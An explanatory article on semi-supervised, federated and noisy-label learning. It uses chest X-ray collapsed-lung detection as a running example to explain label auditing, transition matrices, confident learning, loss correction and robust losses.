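# Learning with imperfect data: semi-supervised, federated and noisy-label learning and their safety implications

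## What makes training data imperfect

Standard machine learning methods assume that there are plenty of training examples, that each one comes with a correct answer, and that they are all in one place. Learning from imperfect data deals with training sets that don't meet these assumptions. Semi-supervised learning is used when only a few examples have answers, federated learning when the examples have to stay at separate sites, and noisy-label learning when some of the answers are wrong. Medical imaging has all of these problems, and errors there can injure people.

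### How supervised learning works

All three fields modify ordinary supervised learning. In supervised learning, a developer collects examples that each pair an input x, such as a chest X-ray, with a label y, the recorded answer, such as 1 for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and 0 for none. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers called parameters, θ, often many millions of them. For each X-ray, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the lung has collapsed.

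Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree with the labels. A loss function ℓ measures the disagreement on one example. The usual choice for yes-or-no tasks is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p, where p is the confidence the model gave to the recorded label. If the label is "collapsed" and the model outputs 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. If the label is "healthy" and the model outputs 0.95, only 0.05 went to the recorded label, and the loss is about 3.0. Training tries to shrink the average of these losses over all N examples, a quantity that Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, write as the empirical risk:

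R(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The computer takes a small random batch of examples, works out which way each parameter would have to move to lower the batch's average loss (the gradient), and moves every parameter a little that way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇R(θ(old))

Here R is the average over the batch, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times.

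The formula uses the recorded label, whether or not it is correct. If that X-ray labelled "healthy" actually shows a collapsed lung, the loss of 3.0 pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will work on new ones, because a large network can fit almost any training set. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fitted an entire training set whatever share of its labels the experimenters had corrupted. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, divided each of four public X-ray collections into 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 10% for the final test. They split by patient, so that no model was tested on patients whose X-rays were in its training data.

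A held-out test score predicts performance in use only if training, test and future examples all come from the same probability distribution. In medicine, for example, that roughly means the same mix of patients, machines and labeling habits.

### Measuring a detector's errors

The detector raises an alarm when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, say 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs that it flags, and specificity is the share of images without a collapsed lung that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold catches more collapsed lungs but also raises more false alarms. For a measure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1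 is perfect.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated detector gives a hundred images a score of 0.8 for collapsed lung, about eighty of them show the condition. A model can rank images well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every score would change the stated probabilities but not the ranking. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of a pretrained medical image model and got an AUROC of 0.839 for collapsed lung, but the probabilities were overconfident. Overconfidence misleads doctors who read the scores and undermines training methods that rely on pseudo-labels, which are labels a model assigns to unlabeled examples and then trains on.

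Rafferty and Rajan's results show how performance can drop when the same-distribution assumption fails. A standard network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, reached an AUROC of 0.941 on PadChest's own test images but 0.642 on images from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. With the decision thresholds unchanged, specificity (averaged over six categories) fell from 0.716 to 0.005, which means the network was flagging nearly everything. Another of their networks learned to identify which of the four collections an image came from and was almost always right, so the images in each collection evidently share identifying features that have nothing to do with disease.

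### Few labels, separate sites, wrong labels

Labels are scarce because the people who can supply them are busy. In *German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) note that software meant to save radiologists' time takes a great deal of their time to develop. According to *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, a program used written reports to label the 224,316 images in CheXpert and the 377,110 in MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, while radiologists labeled only 1,000 reports for CheXpert and 687 for MIMIC-CXR.

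The amount of expert time a label takes depends a good deal on how reliable the label has to be. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers labeled 1,344 X-rays in 2.3 hours on average, or about six seconds each, not counting long pauses. But *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* describes a Vietnamese collection in which three radiologists independently labeled each of 15,000 training images, for 45,000 readings in total, and five had to agree on each of 3,000 test labels.

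Semi-supervised learning uses a few labeled examples and a large pool of unlabeled ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust semi-supervised learning in open environments*, report that on some image tasks it matches fully supervised training even after researchers discard a substantial portion of the labels. It also extends the same-distribution assumption to the unlabeled pool, which has to resemble the labeled examples. If it doesn't, the model can perform worse than one trained on the labeled examples alone.

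Data stays at separate sites largely for legal and institutional reasons. *OCT-FedSIR* (Gholami, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study of retinal images, cites patient privacy (including compliance with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law), data ownership and institutional governance. In federated learning, each site, or client, trains on its own records and sends only the updated model to a server, which merges the updates, most often by averaging them (FedAvg). *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology* (2024) did this across six university hospitals. It notes that most federated research still runs in simulation, which means that most of the published evidence comes from data that could have been pooled.

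Song and colleagues report that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. In medicine, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, attribute wrong labels to the expertise that labeling requires and to disagreement between readers. In chest X-ray collections, another cause is the program that extracts labels from reports. It searches the text for phrases like "pneumothorax", decides whether each mention is positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label. The program can misread negation, and Rafferty and Rajan show a report that ruled out pneumonia but that the program labeled as pneumonia.

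Two radiologists checked labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and each agreed with only 20% to 40% of the collapsed-lung labels. The sample was small, with 20 collapsed-lung images from each collection, and a collapsed lung can be hard to see on a frontal X-ray. Still, across all findings, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of them.

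Extraction can be more accurate than this. Wollek and colleagues' program found collapsed lungs in Munich reports with 99.7% sensitivity and 99.1% specificity. About a quarter of the corresponding images were positive, so roughly 97% of the program's positive labels must have been correct. Yet a detector trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.934 for one trained on manual labels, a larger gap than such a low error rate would suggest.

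Even labels extracted perfectly from a radiology report can differ from what the image shows. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared reports with images for 1,000 chest X-ray studies. Findings extracted from the text amounted to 55.6% of the findings that radiologists marked on the images. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) gives some reasons for such differences. The radiologist who wrote the report had clinical context that the image alone lacks, and labelers usually count a finding as absent if the report leaves it out.

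These problems tend to occur together, and each makes the others harder to handle. Gholami and colleagues cite an estimate that, for retinal scans, a training set with 10% wrong labels must be about four times as large to match one with clean labels, and a set with 20% wrong labels about fourteen times as large. Wrong labels can therefore make an otherwise adequate dataset too small. Ma and colleagues explain that some methods deliberately treat suspect labels as missing and then use semi-supervised learning.

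Wrong labels are harder to find when data is spread across separate sites. Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, point out that nobody can inspect the labels centrally, so a site with bad labels may be noticed only when the shared model gets worse, after the errors have already affected every site. Gholami and colleagues warn that a correctly labeled site can look badly labeled if it has an unusual mix of diseases. Differences between sites also cause problems when labels are scarce. *Federated Semi-Supervised Graph Neural Networks with Prototype-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), on predicting diabetes in pregnancy, criticizes an earlier method for assuming that different hospitals' models should agree on unlabeled cases, which fails when the hospitals serve different populations.

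### When the flaw becomes the task

A model learns whatever features lower its training loss, and a consistent flaw in the data can lower it as well as signs of the disease can. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a well-known type of chest X-ray model that had an AUROC of 0.87 for collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 with a drain in the image and 0.77 without one. When the model flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time on images with drains and 60% on images without.

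The patients without chest drains are the ones who need the detector, since nobody has treated them yet and an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The overall score hid the problem because 80% of the positive test images contained a drain. The test set came from the same archive as the training set and had the same bias.

Later work confirms the pattern, but the size of the gap is uncertain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. However, a program annotated the drains in their negative images, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images they checked by eye, so the true gap could well differ.

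Every disease label in the drain example could be correct. Wrong labels cause the same kind of trouble more directly. Suppose a labeling program misreads one hospital's stock phrase for a small collapsed lung and records "healthy". A model trained on those labels learns that small collapses at that hospital are healthy, and if the same program labeled the test set, the model's wrong answers are scored as correct. A model that read the images properly would be marked wrong. Rafferty and Rajan give the same warning about public X-ray benchmarks, where researchers often test against the automated labels they trained on. Testing against an expert reference set, a small set of examples that specialists have labeled carefully, would expose these label errors. It would have exposed the drain problem only if somebody had also scored images with and without drains separately.

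### Random, systematic and deliberate errors

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can harm a model to very different degrees. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 collapsed lungs, 100 of them small, and the labeling process misses 10% of the 1,000. If the misses are random, about 90 of the small ones are still labeled correctly, and the model can learn from them. If the misses are all small ones, the model has no correctly labeled small collapsed lungs to learn from, and it learns to miss them.

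The simplest kind of random error changes a label to any other with equal probability, and more data helps to average it out. Systematic error follows a pattern, so more data from the same source repeats it. The pattern may depend on the class (in Song and colleagues' example, annotators mislabel a dog as a cat more often than as a fish) or on the individual example, so that hard cases get wrong labels more often. Error that depends on the individual example is called instance-dependent noise.

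In deliberate corruption, or data poisoning, an attacker chooses the errors. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish targeted attacks, which damage performance on one specific task and leave the rest of the model working, from untargeted attacks, which reduce performance in general. A targeted attack may barely change the overall test score.

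### Four hospitals and a collapsed lung

In a hypothetical case, four hospitals want to build a shared detector for collapsed lungs, but privacy rules forbid them to pool their X-rays. A program has extracted a label for each image from its written report, and experts have read some additional images.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| X-rays that the four hospitals hold in total | 100,000 |
| Share that truly show a collapsed lung | 10% |
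| Share of collapsed lungs that the extracted labels miss | 20% |
| Share of other images that the extracted labels wrongly mark as collapsed | 2% |
| Further expert-read images for training | 1,000 |
| Further expert-read images for testing | 1,000 |

The extracted labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. A developer can train on them as they are, try to correct for their errors, or discard them, which leaves 1,000 expert-read training images and 100,000 unlabeled ones. This example treats the experts' readings as the truth, although Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists disagreed on about one label in five.

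The hospitals would see only the extracted labels and the expert-read images, so they would have to estimate the 10%, 20% and 2% figures.

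## Finding out how many labels are wrong

Comparing the share of positive labels with the known prevalence of the disease is an obvious first check, but it can miss errors that offset each other. At the four hospitals, the extraction program labels 9,800 of the 100,000 images as collapsed lungs, which is 9.8% against a true 10%. The figures are close only because the 1,800 images that the program wrongly marks as collapsed nearly offset the 2,000 collapsed lungs that it misses.

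| | Labeled collapsed | Labeled not collapsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly collapsed | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly not collapsed | 1,800 | 88,200 | 90,000 |
| Total | 9,800 | 90,200 | 100,000 |

Although only 3.8% of all the labels are wrong, 18.4% of the positive labels are false (1,800 of 9,800). The higher rate matters more because a model learns what a collapsed lung looks like mostly from the positive labels.

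An auditor tries to fill in this table without knowing the true class of most images. The auditor traces where the labels came from, has experts relabel a random sample, measures how well the labelers agree, estimates the errors in each class, and then decides which labels to replace.

### Tracing labels and checking a sample

Tracing a label means finding out who or what produced it, from what evidence and under what definition. This often shows which errors to expect. *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers* (Polisetty and Godavarthi, 2026) used labels that a program derived from hospital discharge summaries. The program searched for dates and recorded which of two events came first, but its rules sometimes misidentified medication ratios or laboratory values as dates.

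A physician checked 200 of these labels and found 40 wrong (20%, 95% confidence interval 15.0% to 26.1%). The best model matched 98.65% of its test labels, which the same program had produced. If a fifth of those were also wrong, the model must have reproduced more than 90% of the errors, so a high score against the recorded labels is not evidence that the labels are right.

In this check, one reviewer judged whether each recorded label was correct. A stricter design has at least two people label each example without seeing the recorded label, which can sway them. The sample also has to be random for the result to apply to the whole dataset. Polisetty and Godavarthi separately reviewed 120 examples that their models had got wrong and attributed 60% of them to possible label noise, but they warn against applying this figure to the dataset as a whole.

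Suppose the hospitals run the extraction program on the reports for their 1,000 expert-read training images, and that these images are a random sample. About 100 of the images should show a collapsed lung, and the program should miss about 20 of them. It should also wrongly mark about 18 of the other 900. The estimated miss rate is then 20%, with a wide 95% interval of 13% to 29% because it is based on only 100 collapsed lungs. The estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, with a narrower interval of 1.3% to 3.1%.

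### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is misleading when one class is rare. Somebody who called every image healthy would agree with the experts on 90% of the hospitals' images. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The program and the experts agree on 96.2% of images. By chance they would both choose "collapsed" on 0.098 × 0.10 of the images and "not collapsed" on 0.902 × 0.90, which adds up to 82.2%. Kappa is therefore 0.79, compared with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the person who calls everything healthy.

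Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more readers. It uses the same formula, but pₒ is the share of reader pairs that agree, averaged over the images, and pₑ is calculated from each label's share of all the readers' labels.

Kappa depends on prevalence, so values from different populations are hard to compare. With the same error rates, the program would get a kappa of only 0.41 at a clinic where 1% of patients have a collapsed lung. Kappa also measures consistency rather than correctness, so two readers who overlook the same small collapses count as agreeing about them.

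### The transition matrix and three kinds of noise

Correcting for label errors requires knowing which classes the labelers confuse, and how often. A transition matrix records this. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define it in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, each entry is the probability that an example of true class c has the recorded label c′:

T(c, c′) = P(recorded label = c′ | true class = c)

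With expert labels, an auditor can estimate each entry by counting. For the hospitals the matrix is:

| True class | Recorded as collapsed | Recorded as not collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Not collapsed | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The hospitals can use it to calculate the true prevalence, π, from the share of positive labels. Since 0.098 = 0.80π + 0.02(1 − π), π is 0.10.

Label noise is symmetric if every class has the same error rate and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. It is class-conditional if the error rates differ between classes but every example within a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. It is instance-dependent if that likelihood also varies between examples in the same class, in which case a single matrix of error rates cannot describe it.

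The hospitals cannot tell from their matrix which kind they have. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 collapsed lungs are small, and the program misses 60% of the small ones and 10% of the rest. That makes 1,200 + 800 = 2,000 misses, so the matrix stays the same. The auditor would have to count small collapses separately to notice the difference, and a sample of 1,000 images contains only about 20 of them. If the program missed 12 of those, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 39% to 78%, which is wide but enough to show a problem.

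### Confident learning

Experts can relabel only a fraction of a large dataset, so auditors use models to search the rest for errors. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses the recorded labels and a model's predictions to estimate how often each combination of true and recorded class occurs.

The first step is to split the data into four parts, train a model on three and predict the labels of the fourth, then rotate until every example has a prediction. Each prediction then comes from a model that never saw that example's label. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) points out that the predictions would otherwise be overconfident. A network that has memorized a wrong label predicts it with high confidence, which hides the error.

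Each class then gets a threshold equal to the model's average confidence in that class among the examples labeled with it. Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for "collapsed" and 0.95 for "healthy". If an image labeled healthy scores 0.75 for "collapsed", it clears the 0.70 threshold and counts as a likely missed collapse. An image that scores 0.60 for "collapsed" clears neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. If an example clears several thresholds, it is counted under the class with the highest confidence. Separate thresholds matter for rare diseases because a model may give low scores even to real cases.

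The counts cover only the confident predictions, so the method scales them up to the full number of labels. If the counts include 60,000 of the 90,200 "healthy" labels, and 1,200 of those look like collapses, the estimate for all 90,200 is 1,804 collapses. Dividing the scaled counts by the estimated size of each true class gives the transition matrix. The auditor then ranks the suspect labels by the model's confidence in the recorded label minus its highest confidence in any other class, and checks the lowest first.

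Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others when the noise is class-conditional, each recorded label is more likely for its own class than for any other, and no prediction is so far off that it falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

Hard examples can break these conditions. Suppose a model has learned to overlook small lung collapses, and the program correctly labels an image of one. The model gives "healthy" a confidence of 0.97, which is above the 0.95 threshold, so the method flags the correct label. If the program had labeled the same image healthy, the label would have matched the model's prediction and the method would have missed the error. An auditor who deleted every flagged label would throw out the correctly labeled small collapses and keep the mislabeled ones.

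The method also flags many correct labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten well-known datasets and showed flagged examples to five reviewers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three reviewers supported it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, ranging from 15 of 100 for handwritten digits to 275 of 307 for sound clips. The correctly labeled images it flagged included an airplane photographed from its own cockpit and part of an old sewing machine. The method is accurate enough to choose which labels people should check, but far too inaccurate for deleting flagged examples automatically. The reviewers saw only flagged examples, so the study could not measure how many errors the method missed.

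Nguyen and colleagues estimate the transition matrix by training two networks, one on all the data and the other on a growing subset of examples whose recorded labels match the networks' predictions. They use the second network's probabilities in place of true classes. They warn that hard examples with correct labels can cause errors in such methods, and they correct labels only after training has settled. This correction lowered the datasets' label error rates by about 25% on average, so most of the wrong labels remained.

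### What a full recheck of KITTI found

Measuring what automatic audits miss requires thorough relabeling. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabeled the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a dataset for self-driving research. Annotators drew boxes around every person they could find. For each box, at least eleven people then judged whether it contained a real human, and at least eleven judged what the person was doing. The team calculated the probability that a box contained a pedestrian by multiplying the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing". A check of 200 images suggested that the new labels missed about 0.5% of pedestrians.

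The original labels had 896 pedestrians. Under strict rules, Penquitt and colleagues found 206 more that were missing or had badly placed boxes, a reported error rate of 18%. These rules required a probability of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 25 pixels, and excluded regions that KITTI marks as not fully labeled. Without the size and region limits, and with a lower probability threshold, the count rose to 862 and the rate to 49%. The higher count includes many tiny pedestrians that the original labels were not meant to cover, so 18% is the fairer measure of KITTI's errors.

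The automatic methods ranked boxes that an object detector had proposed, so they could not flag a person the detector had not proposed. Of 330 errors involving pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, one detector's proposals covered 186 and another's 260, which left 44% and 21% undetected. When smaller pedestrians were included, up to 66% of errors went undetected. The detectors rarely proposed small pedestrians because their training data contained few labelled examples of them.

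Correcting labels can also introduce errors. In the approach that required the least work, eleven people answered a single question, "Is the object a pedestrian?", which took 38 seconds of work per box. This introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality relabeling adds more errors than it removes. The full procedure took about 48 answers and 125 seconds per box. The comparison somewhat favors the two-question approach, since the reference labels came from it, and some of the "new errors" may reflect different ideas of what a pedestrian is.

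### Models as annotators

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, could take over some of this checking. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) tested several on KITTI after deliberately corrupting about 30% of the annotations. A detector picked out annotations that differed from its predictions, and the vision-language model judged them. GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes and all of the superfluous boxes that reached it, but only 59% of the misplaced boxes. A smaller Llama model caught 14% of misplaced boxes at first and 90% after training on similarly corrupted examples with written explanations.

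These models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well judge box placement better without special training. But even a stronger judge would not catch an error that a dataset repeats consistently, because the detector learns the error and does not flag it, as Vasa and colleagues acknowledge. They corrupted labels at random, so their experiment could not test this. Using the trained Llama model led to the removal of 696 of the 758 corrupted annotations, but also of 46 correct ones, which were often rare or difficult cases. On uncorrupted labels, the system flagged 71 annotations, of which 39 were wrong. The pedestrian recheck casts doubt on Vasa and colleagues' assumption that KITTI was fairly clean to begin with.

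At the four hospitals, a language model could reread the reports and might avoid the negation errors that phrase matching makes, but it could not find a collapse that a report leaves out. The hospitals would need to audit the model as they audited the extraction program, by estimating its own transition matrix from the expert-read sample and counting small collapses separately. Agreement from a second model would add little reassurance if both models make the same mistakes.

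### Deciding what to relabel

At six seconds per image, the fast reading speed reported for one chest X-ray project, checking all 9,800 positive labels would take about 16 hours and could remove 1,800 errors. Checking the 90,200 negative labels would take about 150 hours and could remove 2,000. Starting with the positives would therefore remove more errors per hour, but it would leave every missed collapse uncorrected. It would also lower the share of positive labels from 9.8% to 8.0%, because false positives would no longer offset the missed collapses.

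For the negatives, the hospitals need a ranking. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction*, build one from a small expert-labeled set. They score how poorly an example fits each possible label, then compare that score with the scores of n expert-labeled examples:

p = (number of expert-labeled examples that fit at least as poorly + 1) / (n + 1)

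If four of 99 expert-labeled examples fit as poorly as the example being checked, p is 5/100. A low p for the recorded label and a high p for another suggest that the recorded label is wrong. A low p for every label suggests that the example is an outlier that belongs to none of the classes. In a task of finding papers about drug-induced liver injury, cleaning the training labels raised accuracy from 0.812 to 0.905 in the best case. The wrong labels in that task came from random shuffling, so the result is little evidence of how well cleaning works when errors concentrate on hard cases.

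Labels that outline objects can be partly wrong, so a yes-or-no flag suits them badly. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking satellite images by how little the recorded building outlines overlap with the majority vote of ten networks. Reviewers with a limited budget can then start with the images that have the least overlap.

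Whichever ranking the hospitals choose, they should spend part of the budget on a random sample of the negatives it did not flag. Otherwise they cannot estimate how many collapses it misses.

### When experts disagree

All of this assumes that each example has a true label. In endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, doctors have no single test that can establish the true label. The commentary *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why imaging, surgery and tissue analysis each fall short.

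Ultrasound and MRI are good at finding ovarian cysts and deep disease but often miss superficial disease. Surgeons find the most disease overall but can miss deep lesions hidden under scar tissue. They also operate mainly on patients who probably have the disease. Tissue analysis needs a usable sample, which some operations destroy, and some typical lesions do not meet its criteria. International guidelines no longer name surgery as the gold standard.

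If an MRI specialist records no endometriosis and a surgeon then finds some, the specialist may have overlooked a visible lesion, a label error that a second look at the scan could correct. But the lesion may not show on MRI, in which case "not visible on this scan" and "has endometriosis" are both right. Majority voting would hide this difference, and so would a kappa between the specialist and the surgeon, because kappa counts both cases as the same disagreement.

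Deslandes and colleagues discuss several ways to build labels for endometriosis. An expert's reading of a scan can serve as the label for that kind of scan. This makes the model's output easy to interpret, but the model also learns the expert's mistakes. A label can instead combine imaging, surgery, tissue and symptoms, but it is then noisier. Labels could also record whether patients improved after treatment, although symptoms correlate poorly with the severity of the disease.

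When competent readers still disagree after a second look, keeping their individual answers preserves more information than forcing a single label. The same is true when people judge which of two chatbot answers is better. The KITTI recheck offers some evidence that split votes are informative. Three experts rated 200 of its boxes, and where they answered "maybe", the average probability from the crowd's votes was 0.48.

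The hospitals face a milder version of the endometriosis problem, because a small lung collapse may not show on a frontal X-ray. Before counting errors, they have to decide whether a positive label means the collapse is visible in the image or the patient has one.

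## Training when some labels are wrong

Relabeling rarely removes every error, so developers also need ways to train on data with some wrong labels. Most of these methods rely on the order in which a neural network learns. Sheng, Sun and colleagues explain in *CA2C* that a network fits correctly labeled examples first and mislabeled ones later. Researchers call the later stage memorization.

Early in training, the correctly labeled examples of a class produce similar gradients, while scattered wrong labels produce gradients that point in many directions and partly cancel out. Once the network fits the correctly labeled examples, their losses and gradients become small. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from the wrong labels, and a large network has enough parameters to fit them one by one.

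Ma and colleagues measured how much wrong labels reduce accuracy on PathMNIST, a collection of colon tissue images in nine classes. With 50% symmetric noise in the training labels, an ordinary network's accuracy peaked at 93.8% during training but was only 52.3% at the end. This drop doesn't show up in the training loss, because the loss keeps falling as the network memorizes the wrong labels.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

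Suppose someone replaces half of the labels in a ten-class dataset with labels drawn uniformly at random. A tenth of the new labels are correct by chance, so 55% of the examples in each class end up with the correct label and 5% with each of the nine wrong ones. If 45% of the labels in each class instead flip to one similar class, such as cat to dog, the share of wrong labels is the same, but the correct label leads the most common wrong one by only 55% to 45%.

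When the correct label is only slightly more common than a wrong one, a small sample can reverse their order by chance. Among 20 cat photos that look alike, "dog" labels would outnumber "cat" labels about a quarter of the time. If the errors were scattered across the other classes, a wrong class would almost never come out ahead. Collecting more data helps only if the correct label is more common overall than any wrong one.

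Ma and colleagues also tested instance-dependent noise, using a network trained on clean labels to pick plausible wrong classes for each image. At 50% noise, plain training peaked at 76.6% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for symmetric noise. Stopping training at the peak could not have avoided this drop, because the network had already learned some of the errors as part of the general pattern.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

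If the hospitals know their transition matrix, they can build it into the loss. Forward correction converts the network's probabilities for the true classes, p(c), into probabilities for the recorded labels, and compares those with the dataset:

P(recorded label = c′) = Σ_c T(c, c′) p(c)

loss = −ln P(the label in the dataset)

Suppose the network gives an image a confidence of 0.9 for "collapsed". The extraction program would record "collapsed" with probability 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.722. If the dataset labels the image "not collapsed", the loss is −ln 0.278 = 1.28 instead of the usual −ln 0.1 = 2.30, because the matrix accounts for missed collapses. After training, the hospitals drop the conversion and use the network's confidence directly.

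Backward correction changes the losses instead. It multiplies the list of ordinary losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of the matrix:

corrected losses = T⁻¹ × ordinary losses

For the same image, the ordinary losses are 0.105 for "collapsed" and 2.303 for "not collapsed", and the corrected losses are −0.458 and 2.359. If the lung has collapsed, the program records "collapsed" 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.80 × (−0.458) + 0.20 × 2.359 = 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss on the true label. The correction is therefore right on average. But the corrected loss falls without limit as the network's confidence in a recorded label approaches 1, so a network that memorizes the recorded labels can keep lowering it. An average training loss below zero is a sign that this has begun.

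*Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) traces these methods to networks with an extra linear layer that learned the matrix during training. In 2017, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues estimated the matrix from the outputs of a network trained on the noisy labels. A later method, GLC, also used a set of clean labels, as the hospitals could with their expert-read images.

Both corrections assume that one matrix fits every image in a class. This assumption fails if, as in the earlier example, the program misses 60% of small collapses and 10% of the rest. If the network can recognize small collapses, plain training teaches it to output 0.40 for them, the share that the program labels as collapsed. Forward correction with the overall matrix raises the output only to 0.49, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still miss all of them. With the correct miss rate for small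 collapses, the output would be 1. To notice this problem, the hospitals would have to check small collapses separately, as in the audit.

Estimating the matrix from noisy labels alone adds further error. Ma and colleagues tested two methods that do this, T-Revision and VolMinNet, on PathMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise. The methods scored 53.1% and 54.0%, below the 56.5% of plain training. Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-Only Dependent Label Noise Model Through Loss Correction*, instead estimate one error probability for each example in yes-or-no tasks, and report good results on images, audio and tables. In principle, this would suit the hospitals better, but they have only about 20 expert-read small collapses to check the estimates against.

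### Robust losses

Training with a robust loss does not require a noise transition matrix. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) gives the classic condition for robustness, which is that the loss is symmetric. A loss is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant, C, whatever the network outputs. Mean absolute error, which can be written as 1 − p for a confidence p in the recorded label, meets this condition because the confidences for the K labels add up to 1, so C = K − 1.

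If a share η of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the expected loss on the noisy labels is

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (loss on the true label) + ηC/(K − 1)

If each label in a ten-class problem has a 45% chance of being wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely, the expected mean absolute error on the noisy labels is half the expected error on the true labels plus a constant. The same parameters therefore minimize both, which is not guaranteed with cross-entropy.

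However, networks learn slowly with mean absolute error. With cross-entropy, an example pushes on the network's raw score for the recorded label with strength 1 − p, where p is the network's confidence in that label. With mean absolute error, the strength is p(1 − p). If p is 0.05, the push is 0.95 with cross-entropy and about 0.05 with mean absolute error. The smaller push limits the influence of wrong labels, but it limits the influence of correctly labeled hard examples just as much.

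Generalized cross-entropy (GCE), from 2018, is a compromise:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

The generalized cross-entropy loss behaves like cross-entropy when q is near 0 and is mean absolute error when q = 1. With q = 0.7, the push in the same example is about 0.12.

Hu and Ma compared GCE with many other losses, including their own, BEF. BEF combines a term that favors the recorded class over the others with a term that compares the recorded class with each of the others in turn. The table gives test accuracy in percent for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for two large collections of web images.

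| Training labels | Cross-entropy | GCE | BEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric noise | 58.1 | 82.3 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-conditional noise | 73.6 | 72.8 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10, noisiest set of human labels | 61.8 | 75.3 | 82.0 |
| WebVision | 65.5 | 69.9 | 72.2 |
| Clothing1M | 68.0 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

Both robust losses help a lot with symmetric noise, which is the kind the theory covers best. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, BEF still gains 20 points. On Clothing1M, whose labels come from the text around online shopping photos, it gains only 2 points, although Li and Zhu put the share of wrong labels at about 38.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because for Clothing1M Hu and Ma started with a network already trained on other images, which may have left less room for improvement.

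Robust losses can also reduce accuracy when the labels are correct. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset with clean labels, a symmetric version of cross-entropy reached 29.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. This failure is easy to notice because a network that learns too little also scores poorly on its training data.

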